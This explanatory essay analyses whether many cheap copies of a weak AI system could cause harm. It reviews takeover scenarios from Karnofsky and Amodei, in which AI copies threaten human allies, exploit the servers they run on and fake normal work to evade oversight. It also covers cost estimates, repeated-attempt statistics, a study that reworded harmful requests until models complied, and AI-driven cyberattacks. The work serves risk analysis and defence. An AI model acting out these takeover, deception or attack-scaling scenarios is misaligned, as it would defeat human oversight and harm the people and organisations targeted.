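# Can many cheap copies of a narrow AI system be dangerous when one copy is not?

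## What is claimed about many copies of a weak system?

Most accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concern a highly capable system. Another argument is that a system that can do little harm alone might do a great deal when someone runs a million copies of it at once. Training an AI system adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system performs its task. The weights then determine what the system does, so anyone who has them can duplicate the system exactly, which isn't possible with human skill. A copy is one running instance of the trained system, and all copies have the same weights.

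The argument is least obvious for a narrow system, which is competent at a limited range of tasks and weak outside it. Two weaknesses come up often, in embodiment and in data efficiency. Embodiment means having sensors and a body, or control of machines, to act in the physical world. Many AI systems lack it or handle it badly. A system with poor data efficiency needs a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill, and may need thousands of tries to learn what a person picks up in a few.

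A hypothetical program writes messages to trick people into sending money. It writes clumsily, cannot hold a telephone conversation, and learns nothing from the replies it gets. It sends a hundred messages a day and fools one recipient in ten thousand, so a single copy finds a victim about every hundred days. A million copies find ten thousand victims a day, although each copy is no more capable than before. But if a bank requires a telephone call before it releases a large sum, every copy fails at the call. A mail filter that recognises the program's style can also block all of them.

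### The premises

The claim that numbers can make up for weakness needs four premises:

1. Copies are cheap compared with developing the system in the first place.
2. The efforts of the copies add up, or combine into more than a sum.
3. The total reaches a level of harm that one copy cannot reach.
4. Defences do not grow as fast as the number of copies.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, partly accept that copies are cheap, since a developer need not repeat the training for each one, whereas every human expert must be educated separately. But each copy still uses computation, memory, energy and maintenance, and useful work may also depend on local information, tools and permissions that do not come with the weights. The fraud program, for example, needs accounts to send from. For such reasons they call counting copies "an inadequate measure of effective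 capability". The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, among others, has published an estimate of how many copies a given budget buys, which is a separate, empirical question.

The copies' efforts may just add up or may combine, depending on whether the copies work together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, built a mathematical model of AI agents that break into computers to start more agents. When the agents work separately, growth depends only on how capable each one is, not on how many there are at the start. When they collaborate, there can be a population threshold above which the group grows and below which it shrinks, though no single agent has improved. Crawley and Tanaka describe this as a toy model, and it assumes that collaborating agents succeed more as their numbers rise.

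Anyone using the premise about harm has to say which harm they mean. Ten thousand fraud victims a day would be a severe crime wave, but civilisation would survive it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three extreme outcomes (human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future) and ask for separate evidence at each step from the first failure to the permanent loss. Evidence of serious disruption supports only the early steps. The type of harm matters for weak copies because some harms, such as stolen money, add up from many small acts, while others require at least one act that every copy may be too weak to perform.

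On defences, the same paper describes a "capability–control gap", G = C_AI − C_control, or what AI systems can bring about minus the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to check, restrain and interrupt them. The paper offers no common scale for the two quantities, and notes that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. It also makes a point close to the thesis about weak systems, that a limited system can be hard to control when its operators deploy it at sufficient scale. The volume of decisions can overwhelm human reviewers, and an operator may expand a deployment before institutions can revise their safeguards. But defences can scale too, as the mail filter shows. Since copies share weights, they may share weaknesses, and one remedy may then work against all of them. So the premise looks strongest where each harmful act needs its own human attention,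 and weakest where the defence is software that its owner can copy.

### Four ways in which numbers could matter

The simplest claim is that independent copies, which run at the same time and exchange nothing, do more of the same thing. The harm then grows in proportion to the number of copies until targets or resources run out.

Independent copies can also make more attempts at a goal that needs only one success. Suppose the fraud program writes only to one large company, and one deceived employee would let it in. If each message has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of working, independently of the others, a hundred thousand messages make success almost certain. But if every employee spots the same clumsy phrase, a hundred thousand messages are no more likely to work than one. More attempts also do not help if each has no chance of success.

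Division of labour requires a team of copies that share the work, communicate and combine their results. One copy could collect names while others draft and check messages. The team can finish a job too large for one copy, but a single copy must be able to do each piece, and someone or something has to divide the job into pieces.

Pooled learning, by contrast, changes the copies themselves, because the experience of many is used to improve all of them through shared weights or shared notes. Drexler (2019) explains in *Reframing Superintelligence* that if N agents pool what they encounter, the time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls to 1/N, and so does each agent's share of the training cost. If they each learn alone, adding more agents does not shorten the time to learn a task. His example is Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware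 and using the whole fleet's driving in a central development process. Drexler adds that a new machine can acquire the resulting skill through a software download, while teaching elementary mathematics to children takes millions of person-years a year. Pooling is therefore a natural reply to the objection that a system with poor data efficiency learns too slowly to be dangerous, at least for skills that many copies can practise at once.

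### Bostrom, Karnofsky and Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "collective superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The forum entry *Collective superintelligence* uses his definition, a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book from the same year, also describes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, and a quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The collective form suits tasks that split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. According to the guide's summary, digital minds have some advantages here because their owners can duplicate them at will, duplicates may have well-aligned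 goals, and some kinds could share memories.

The guide also gives a reason to doubt that adding members can make up for a lack of ability. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but ten people searching together would find it only somewhat faster. In the discussion below the guide, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The figures are weak evidence about what extra minds achieve, because they come from lists of notable advances, which may include a similar number of entries for each period regardless of the true output.

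Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the number of AI copies central to his argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He considers only whether AI systems could defeat humanity, not why they might attack. He supposes that a system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer is developed around 2036, and that it takes far more computing power to train than to run. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware to run further copies.

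The forum post *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply from the same year, gives the figures behind the estimate: roughly 10^30 computing operations to train the system and 10^14 per second to run it. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years.

Karnofsky argued that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, and he repeated the argument in a 2023 interview with Robert Wiblin, which Wiblin and Harris published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. He said that people who doubt that extreme intelligence confers extreme power could set that idea aside and suppose only that AI will be "as capable as the most capable humans", in very large numbers. Wiblin summarized this as meaning that humanity could be "beaten by force of numbers".

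Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that each copy is even more capable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each instance is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The resources used to train the model can run millions of instances, which can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei writes that if 50 million of them appeared somewhere in the world, they would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if they chose to.

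All three accounts assume that each member of the group is capable. Karnofsky and Amodei state this assumption explicitly. Bostrom's definition sets no minimum for each intellect, but it requires high performance across many very general domains, which a thousand copies of a system that works in only one domain would not achieve. Bostrom also cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that human achievement owes much to better individual brains, not only to living in a large society.

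### What is left when the copies are weak

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies win by doing skilled work. They recruit human allies by promises or threats, find security holes in the servers they run on, stage a false appearance of normal work, trade on financial markets, and develop weapons. If no copy can do or learn one of these jobs, adding more copies does not provide the missing ability. His reply to the objection that software has no body depends on the same skills. He compares the copies to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet, and argues that people would be right to fear them. The comparison is much weaker if those humans are unskilled and slow to learn. Amodei's reply, that AI systems could take over existing robots or build new ones, also assumes that the systems are capable of doing so.

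*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* questions whether the number of copies matters much, even when each copy is capable. Its author, a self-described non-specialist, finds the takeover conclusion plausible but does not consider hundreds of millions of copies "particularly critical" to it. The author gives more weight to rivalry between states. Governments racing for an advantage might voluntarily build fortified AI sites, giving the systems the protected base that they acquire by stealth in Karnofsky's scenario. The author also doubts that anyone could employ so many new workers within a year or so, because a manager would have to design jobs and a hierarchy for them, and physical products would still need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval.

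This reply makes it harder to argue that many weak systems could be dangerous. If the conclusion about capable copies depends on their ability and circumstances, the arguments for it give little support to the idea that numbers alone are enough, and any danger from weak copies would have to come mostly from their numbers. According to the post, though, a million drones watching a city might be easier to manage than a thousand office workers, whose tasks must happen in the right order and without conflicts. Narrow, repetitive work may suit large numbers better than the research and trading that Karnofsky describes.

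Running many copies of a weak system can help on certain kinds of task. It can help when each copy has a small chance of success and the copies don't all fail together, when the work splits into pieces that one copy can manage, or when the copies can overcome their weakness by pooling experience. Much of the literature on AI agents concerns capable general models, so it offers less evidence on this than it might seem to. Crawley and Tanaka cite a recent case in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Results from such agents are at best indirect evidence about 10,000 copies of a narrow program.

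### Copies of one system and combinations of many

This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that many *different* narrow systems, joined together, can have broad abilities. Drexler argued for the latter in 2019 under the name "comprehensive AI services". He expected general ability to come from many specialised services, some of which coordinate others, and he compared them to tiles that cover a space of tasks. In those terms, a second copy of a system lies on top of the first, so it increases how much work gets done on the same tasks but covers no new ones. Drexler notes that human organisations surpass individuals by employing "not just many individuals", but people with differentiated knowledge and skills.

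One of Drexler's examples shows where the differences can come from. A 2017 translation system contained thousands of small "expert" networks with the same design, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts specialised in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them roles. By the time they were useful as a group, they had different weights and had become different systems, whereas selecting among exact copies would have made no difference to the result.

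*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presents the current form of Drexler's idea. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to perform any task that humans routinely perform, may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it. For example, a group could produce a financial report by having one agent coordinate, another search for news and company filings, another extract the figures, and another run code to analyse trends. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to prepare for. Its agents are not weak in the sense at issue here, since the models of the time could already reason at PhD level on some hard problems while failing at easier ones.

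The two claims overlap somewhat. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in such a group may be copies of a single base model that differ only in their tools and instructions. Amodei imagines groups of instances that receive extra training for particular tasks, which changes their weights, so they are no longer strictly copies. In both cases the group can do more kinds of tasks because its members differ, and a handful of members may be enough. For example, the fraud program could pass the bank's telephone check with the help of one speech system, but not with any number of additional copies of itself.

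## How many copies could be run, and at what cost?

The argument's first premise is that copies are cheap compared with developing the system. This comparison is easiest to make for language models, because the costs of training and running one depend on the same few numbers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word.

### Training and running

A standard "dense" model uses all N of its weights to produce each token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 2N operations. The research group Epoch AI uses the same rule in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) to estimate how much text the world's chips can produce.

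In training, the model processes each token in the same way, at a cost of 2N. The training program then works back through the network to find how every weight should change, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Dividing by the cost of one token of output gives

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

so the computation that trains a model could also produce about three times as many tokens as the model learned from. If the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens of output. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute, produces about 315 million tokens in a year. The training budget would then run about 143,000 copies for a year without a break. This leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which make development more expensive still, and also the text that a running copy has to read.

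The number of weights cancels out of the ratio of training cost to running cost. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on the same text, costs a tenth as much to train and a tenth as much to run, so its training budget also pays for running 143,000 copies for a year. But chips that can run 143,000 copies of the large model can run about 1.4 million of the small one. Narrow systems can often be small because they do only a few things, so someone with a fixed set of chips can choose between fewer capable copies and many more weak ones.

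Copies can also share one set of weights in a computer's memory. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token (for such a model, N means the active weights). The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia chips has to read them from memory at each step, but one reading serves all the copies running at once, each handling one user's conversation. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the rack takes about 0.97 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 200 users. For 870 users, more than four times as many, it takes about 1.3 seconds, which is only about a third longer.

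### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023 Steinhardt used the ratio of training to running costs to forecast how much work a large language model of 2030 could do. He began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose training budget would have bought about 900 billion tokens of output. He assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that speed, 900 billion tokens is about 3,400 years of work.

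Steinhardt then expected training computation to grow about 33,000-fold by 2030. Under the scaling rule he used, developers get the best results by enlarging the model and its training text in proportion, so the text grows only with the square root of the computation, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 had also been about four times too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Together these factors gave about 2.5 million years of work. Steinhardt lowered the figure to 1.8 million because developers might run short of text. He gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million years, meant to cover only the middle half of the possibilities.

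Steinhardt also expected each copy to work at five times human speed, so 1.8 million copies would finish the work in 2.4 months. That requires enough hardware to repeat the whole training computation in 2.4 months. If training had taken 1.2 years, the longest duration he considered, the chips used for it could run only 1.5 million copies at human speed, and the work would also take 1.2 years.

The researcher Rose Hadshar converted the forecast into human jobs. She calculated that doing 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people working eight hours a day, five days a week. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and Germany's whole labour force is about 44 million. Her figure is so high partly because software can run without breaks, and a full year has more than four times as many hours as a working year. Hadshar concluded that the model could double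 the amount of software engineering, but would not do more work than all of humanity.

That comparison assumes the copies can do software engineering. Steinhardt named three obstacles to using such a workforce: its skills would differ from people's, experiments in the outside world would still take time and money, and copies would get stuck without supervision. A narrow system's 1.8 million years of work would also be limited to the few things it can do.

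AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a later forecast, projects fewer but faster copies. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. This depends on large efficiency gains before then.

### Prices and hardware in 2026

Public prices give a rough idea of what copies cost someone who owns no chips. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its GPT-6 family, and half that for work that can wait. OpenAI's newest top model costs $40 per million, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same price. The table applies these prices to copies that each write 10 tokens a second all year, and counts only the text they write.

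| Model | Per million output tokens | One copy for a year | 143,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | about $160 | about $22 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | about $3,150 | $450 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | about $12,600 | $1.8 billion |

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a Chinese competitor, is priced in the same range as Luna, at RMB 4 (a little over half a dollar) outside peak hours and twice that at peak, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). The lowest prices have also fallen fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of the previous Luna model by roughly 80%, to $1.20. By the autumn, that model's successor cost less than half the reduced price.

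Having a model read text can cost more than having it write. Epoch AI assumes that a typical request involves reading 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 written. At that ratio, and without discounts for repeated text, a year of GPT-6 Luna costs about $410, compared with $160 for writing alone. Large projects with the strongest models are still expensive. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated the cost of OpenAI's 10,000-agent mathematics run at $15 million at public prices. These prices are all for general models, and a small network built for one task could cost much less to run.

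Enough hardware already exists to run very large numbers of copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit of computing power) at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents, most of them outside the leading labs.

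Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also calculated that if they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for between 50 million and 2 billion copies. The forty-fold range comes entirely from differences in how much text each copy has in its context.

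### What limits the number

Memory is one reason for that range. The copies share the model's weights, but each needs its own working memory for the text it is handling. For Kimi K2.6, that is about 265 megabytes for 8,500 tokens. Longer texts also take more arithmetic per token. With 8,000 tokens of input each, a rack can run about 870 copies before adding more only slows the others down, but with 25,000 tokens it reaches that point at about 130.

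Anyone who wants to run a billion copies also has to outbid the people already using the chips. Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of a given size to grow 3.4-fold a year, while its rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold a year. If that continues, large models will become more expensive to use. Small models would be less affected, which again favours running copies of weak models over strong ones.

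Each copy uses little power, but the total can be large. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Earlier that year, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that about 480,000 H100-equivalents were enough for 7 million "digital workers". At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that is about 75 watts per worker. A billion workers would need about 75 gigawatts, roughly 40 times what OpenAI's fleet drew. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* suggests that energy may increasingly limit such deployments. Its author, an energy engineer new to computing, presents the model as an initial exploration, not a forecast.

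Communication becomes expensive when every copy has to read what every other copy writes. Suppose 1,000 copies of GPT-6 Luna each write a 1,000-token report. The writing costs about 50 cents. If each copy then reads all the other reports, they read about a billion tokens in total, for about $100. With 10,000 copies, the writing costs $5 and the reading about $10,000. OpenAI charges a tenth as much for repeated text that it has stored, but even at that price, ten times as many copies would cost about a hundred times as much in reading. A lead agent that passes on summaries avoids most of this reading, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. But the group then depends on a strong, expensive model to lead it.

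Tools can cost more than the copy that uses them. OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes of its smallest container, an isolated workspace where a model can run programs. Keeping one open all year costs about $790, five times as much as the text a GPT-6 Luna copy would write in that time. One web search a minute would add more than $5,000 a year.

Paying to run more copies of a system does not necessarily expand what it is permitted to do. If each copy can only read a database, even a million copies cannot alter it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system's credentials determine which operations it can carry out, so identical models can pose very different risks. They recommend assessing the whole deployed system, including its memory, tools and credentials.

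### Why a count of copies misleads

The number of copies can matter little, as in the earlier example of the fraud program. At 200 tokens a message and 10 tokens a second, each of the million copies would finish its hundred daily messages in about 33 minutes, so about 23,000 copies running around the clock could send the same number. At GPT-6 Luna's price, the text would cost $10,000 a day, or about one dollar for each of the ten thousand victims. But if an email provider allowed each account 500 messages a day, the fraudster would also need 200,000 accounts, and the number of accounts, rather than the number of copies, would limit how many messages could be sent.

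It is also hard to convert copies into an equivalent number of human workers. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that output equals the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure the same output equals the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Another method, dividing the fleet's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. These figures apply only to tasks that the model can already do.

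The same difficulty affects any check on Steinhardt's forecast. At his rate of 500 tokens a minute, day and night, about 26 million copies would produce 19 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could therefore have produced his 1.8 million years of text in under a month. But he was forecasting how much text could be produced with one model's training budget, and he noted that a company could add more hardware to run the model. Also, a year's worth of text is not the same as a year's worth of useful work, as the token counts for software tasks show.

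Sienicki and Sienicki add that parallel copies may coordinate unreliably and that their outputs may not be independent. The number of copies limits how much a system can attempt, but the number of successes also depends on the task, what the copies can access, and how strongly their failures are correlated.

### Copies that need bodies

With robots and drones, only the software is cheap to copy. Somebody has to build each body, charge or fuel it, and bring it to the place where it will act. If a small drone cost $500, a million of them would cost $500 million, not including power and transport, while the same file of weights could be downloaded to every drone.

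Robots are also harder to redeploy than software. An operator can stop a software copy in one data centre and start another elsewhere within minutes, but a robot has to travel, its battery runs down and its parts wear out. If a robot is destroyed, the operator loses the whole cost of the machine, whereas a software copy that has been shut down costs little to restart. For the same reasons, physical data costs much more to collect than digital data, which is partly why Steinhardt expected AI systems to master machines more slowly than digital tools.

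A system does not need new bodies if it can take control of machines that other people have already built and delivered. It is then limited by the number of machines it can reach and the security of their control systems, not by the cost of manufacture. Extra copies help only if they can get past that security.

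## What can copies do by numbers alone?

Independent copies exchange nothing, so a larger number of them adds only more attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts do not affect one another, the probability that n of them all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an attempt to break into a company's network has a one in a thousand chance of working, so p = 0.001. One copy making one attempt will almost certainly fail. If a thousand copies each try once, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets in, and with three thousand copies the chance is 95%. While p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of attempts, n. If each attempt is a tenth as likely to work, ten times as many attempts give about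 the same chance of success. This is the best mathematical support for the idea that numbers can make up for weakness, but it rests on two assumptions that often fail for copies of one system.

### Impossible cases and alert defenders

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But copies with the same weights may all be unable to enter some networks, for example because the break-in requires a phone call. Suppose this is true of 40% of networks, while the average chance per attempt is still 0.001. Then p must be about 0.0017 on the other 60%. At least one of a thousand attempts on such a network succeeds 81% of the time, so the chance across all networks is 49%, and more attempts can't raise it above 60%.

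The formula also assumes that failures have no consequences. Suppose instead that copies try one after another, and that each failure has a 1% chance of alerting a defender who then stops every copy. An attempt now succeeds with probability 0.001, raises the alarm with probability 0.00999, and otherwise changes nothing. Only the first two outcomes end the contest, so success comes first with probability

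0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00999) ≈ 9%

The contest lasts 91 attempts on average, and most of a thousand copies would never get a turn.

| Attempts | Formula alone | 40% of cases impossible | 1% chance of alarm per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 49% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 60% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% | 9.1% |

The 9% figure holds only if the defender reacts at once. If the copies can make another 100 attempts between the alarm and the shutdown, their chance of success rises to about 18%, and with another 1,000 attempts, to about 67%. So running many copies at the same time helps against an alert defender, because more attempts fit into the defender's reaction time.

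Both corrections protect a particular target much better than they protect a population of targets. An attacker who does not care which company it breaks into can try a thousand of them. If each company has its own defender and the defenders do not warn one another, the attacker will break into about 91. If the companies all rely on one defender, such as a mail provider that blocks the copies everywhere, the first alarm ends the campaign, usually before the attacker has broken into any of them.

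### Repeated sampling of language models

Researchers have measured how success grows with attempts by giving a language model the same problem many times. The answers vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The best-known study, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), counted a problem as solved if any of up to 10,000 answers was correct, and called the share of problems solved this way "coverage". Its models are far behind current ones, so it is now mostly of historical interest. The table compares some of the study's results with what the formula would give if every problem in a set were equally hard.

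| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula, if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | about 100% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | about 100% |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | 86% |
| Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) | 0% |

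With 250 attempts, DeepSeek's model beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which repaired 43% of the faults. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model solved more problems than a single attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at under a third of the price. But the three models that improved still fell well short of what the simple formula predicts, because the problems were not equally hard and most of the extra attempts went to problems the models could hardly ever solve.

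Pythia-160M is the closest of these models to the weak systems discussed here. It has 160 million weights, while some current models have a trillion. It solved almost none of the mathematics problems with one attempt at each, but more than half with repeated attempts. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the study marked only the final answer. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but these answers came from a much larger model on easier problems. Eight Pythia models of different sizes solved no programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

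Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why progress over a whole set of problems is so much slower than the formula suggests. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails does shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance across problems shrinks much more slowly, following a power law. After k attempts, the share still unsolved is roughly proportional to k^(−b), where b is smaller when more problems have a success rate close to zero. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, and about ten times as many if b is 0.3.

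The same pattern appeared in attacks on AI models. Schaeffer and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers repeatedly varied each of 159 harmful requests until a model complied. For most models, the average success rate followed a power law. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception because it complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no highly resistant requests to slow the rise in the average.

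*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law for any set of problems whose chances of success follow a power law near zero, at first assuming a perfect check on the answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reaches the same result and adds that the unsolved share falls faster than any power law when problems with a tiny chance of success are very rare.

In both cases, enough attempts will solve every problem. This fails if the success rate on some problems is exactly zero, as with the 40% of networks above, and a zero rate is hard to distinguish by experiment from a very low one. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the true rate may be zero or one in a million. Someone who makes a hundred million attempts would get no successes at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

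### Knowing which attempt worked

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the model's answers is correct, even if nobody could pick that answer out from thousands of wrong ones. Brown and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A correct answer that only a few copies in ten thousand reach cannot win a majority vote.

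An automatic check that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits how accurate many copies can be. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are right and another 2% are wrong but pass the check. The first answer to pass is then right one time in three, whether ten copies are working or a million. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in two standard sets of programming exercises, whose tests do not catch every error. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so no number of attempts could make them as accurate as a sufficiently strong model was in one. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

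The need to test results limits narrow systems in science and engineering more than in crime. A system can propose a thousand designs for a new material, but somebody has to make and test samples to find out which ones work. Stolen passwords need no separate test, because the account's own login system accepts or rejects each one.

### How often models make the same errors

Using several different models may not avoid the blind spots of one, because different models also tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or underlying architecture.

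*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made almost no difference. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as accurate as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. However many forecasters are added, this number stays below 1/r, which is 5 for a correlation of 0.2 and about 1.3 for 0.77.

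Those figures are for models that different companies trained separately. Copies of one model differ only in the random choices they make while running. These choices affect the answers, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model five times on every question and compares all 25 pairings of runs between two models. But random variation gives a copy no knowledge that the weights lack, so it helps only with problems that the system can already solve sometimes, even if only once in a thousand attempts.

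Correlated errors therefore harm some uses of copies more than others. Adding a thousand copies does little to improve a forecast made by vote, but it can still help a lot when only one copy needs to succeed, if success is possible and easy to recognise.

### Cyberattacks that need no new idea

Automated break-ins meet both conditions, and they rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued guidance about attackers who use agent programs such as ARTEX. Developers built these programs for security testers, who look for weaknesses in a network with the owner's permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agency warned that the "volume, intensity and duration" of such attacks could overwhelm organisations. The attackers often run the programs cheaply, on open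 models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

The attacks used familiar methods. The programs got in through default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the interfaces that software uses to exchange data. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*, the main change was speed, and a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. Any one organisation may be unlikely to have such a weakness, but the programs can try a great many organisations and keep trying.

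Several of the NCSC's recommendations directly change the quantities in the formula. Limits on requests and new accounts reduce the number of attempts. Replacing default passwords reduces a small chance of success to zero. The agency also recommends tripwires, such as fake login details placed where no legitimate user would look. These make a failed attempt more likely to raise the alarm. They also make it harder for the attacker to tell which attempts worked, because an agent that finds a fake password appears to have succeeded and wastes further attempts on it.

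Whether defenders can react fast enough is less certain. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that automated defence might struggle to keep up with automated attack. An attacker can run an agent without caring what it breaks, but a company must be sure that an automatic response won't shut down its own business. Making sure delays the response, which gives copies time for more attempts after the first alarm.

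The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes by 2027. In its 2026 annual report, it likewise expected AI to scale up existing techniques more than to find new vulnerabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The same story mentions two critical flaws, found with AI a week earlier, in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites. So AI can help find new flaws, even though the autumn's attacks were not novel.

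More copies of a weak model may not make up for the lack of a better one. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. More copies of the older model might eventually have succeeded, but the improvement came from a better model. The institute had switched off the newer models' safeguards, and the test did not show whether those models could evade a capable security team.

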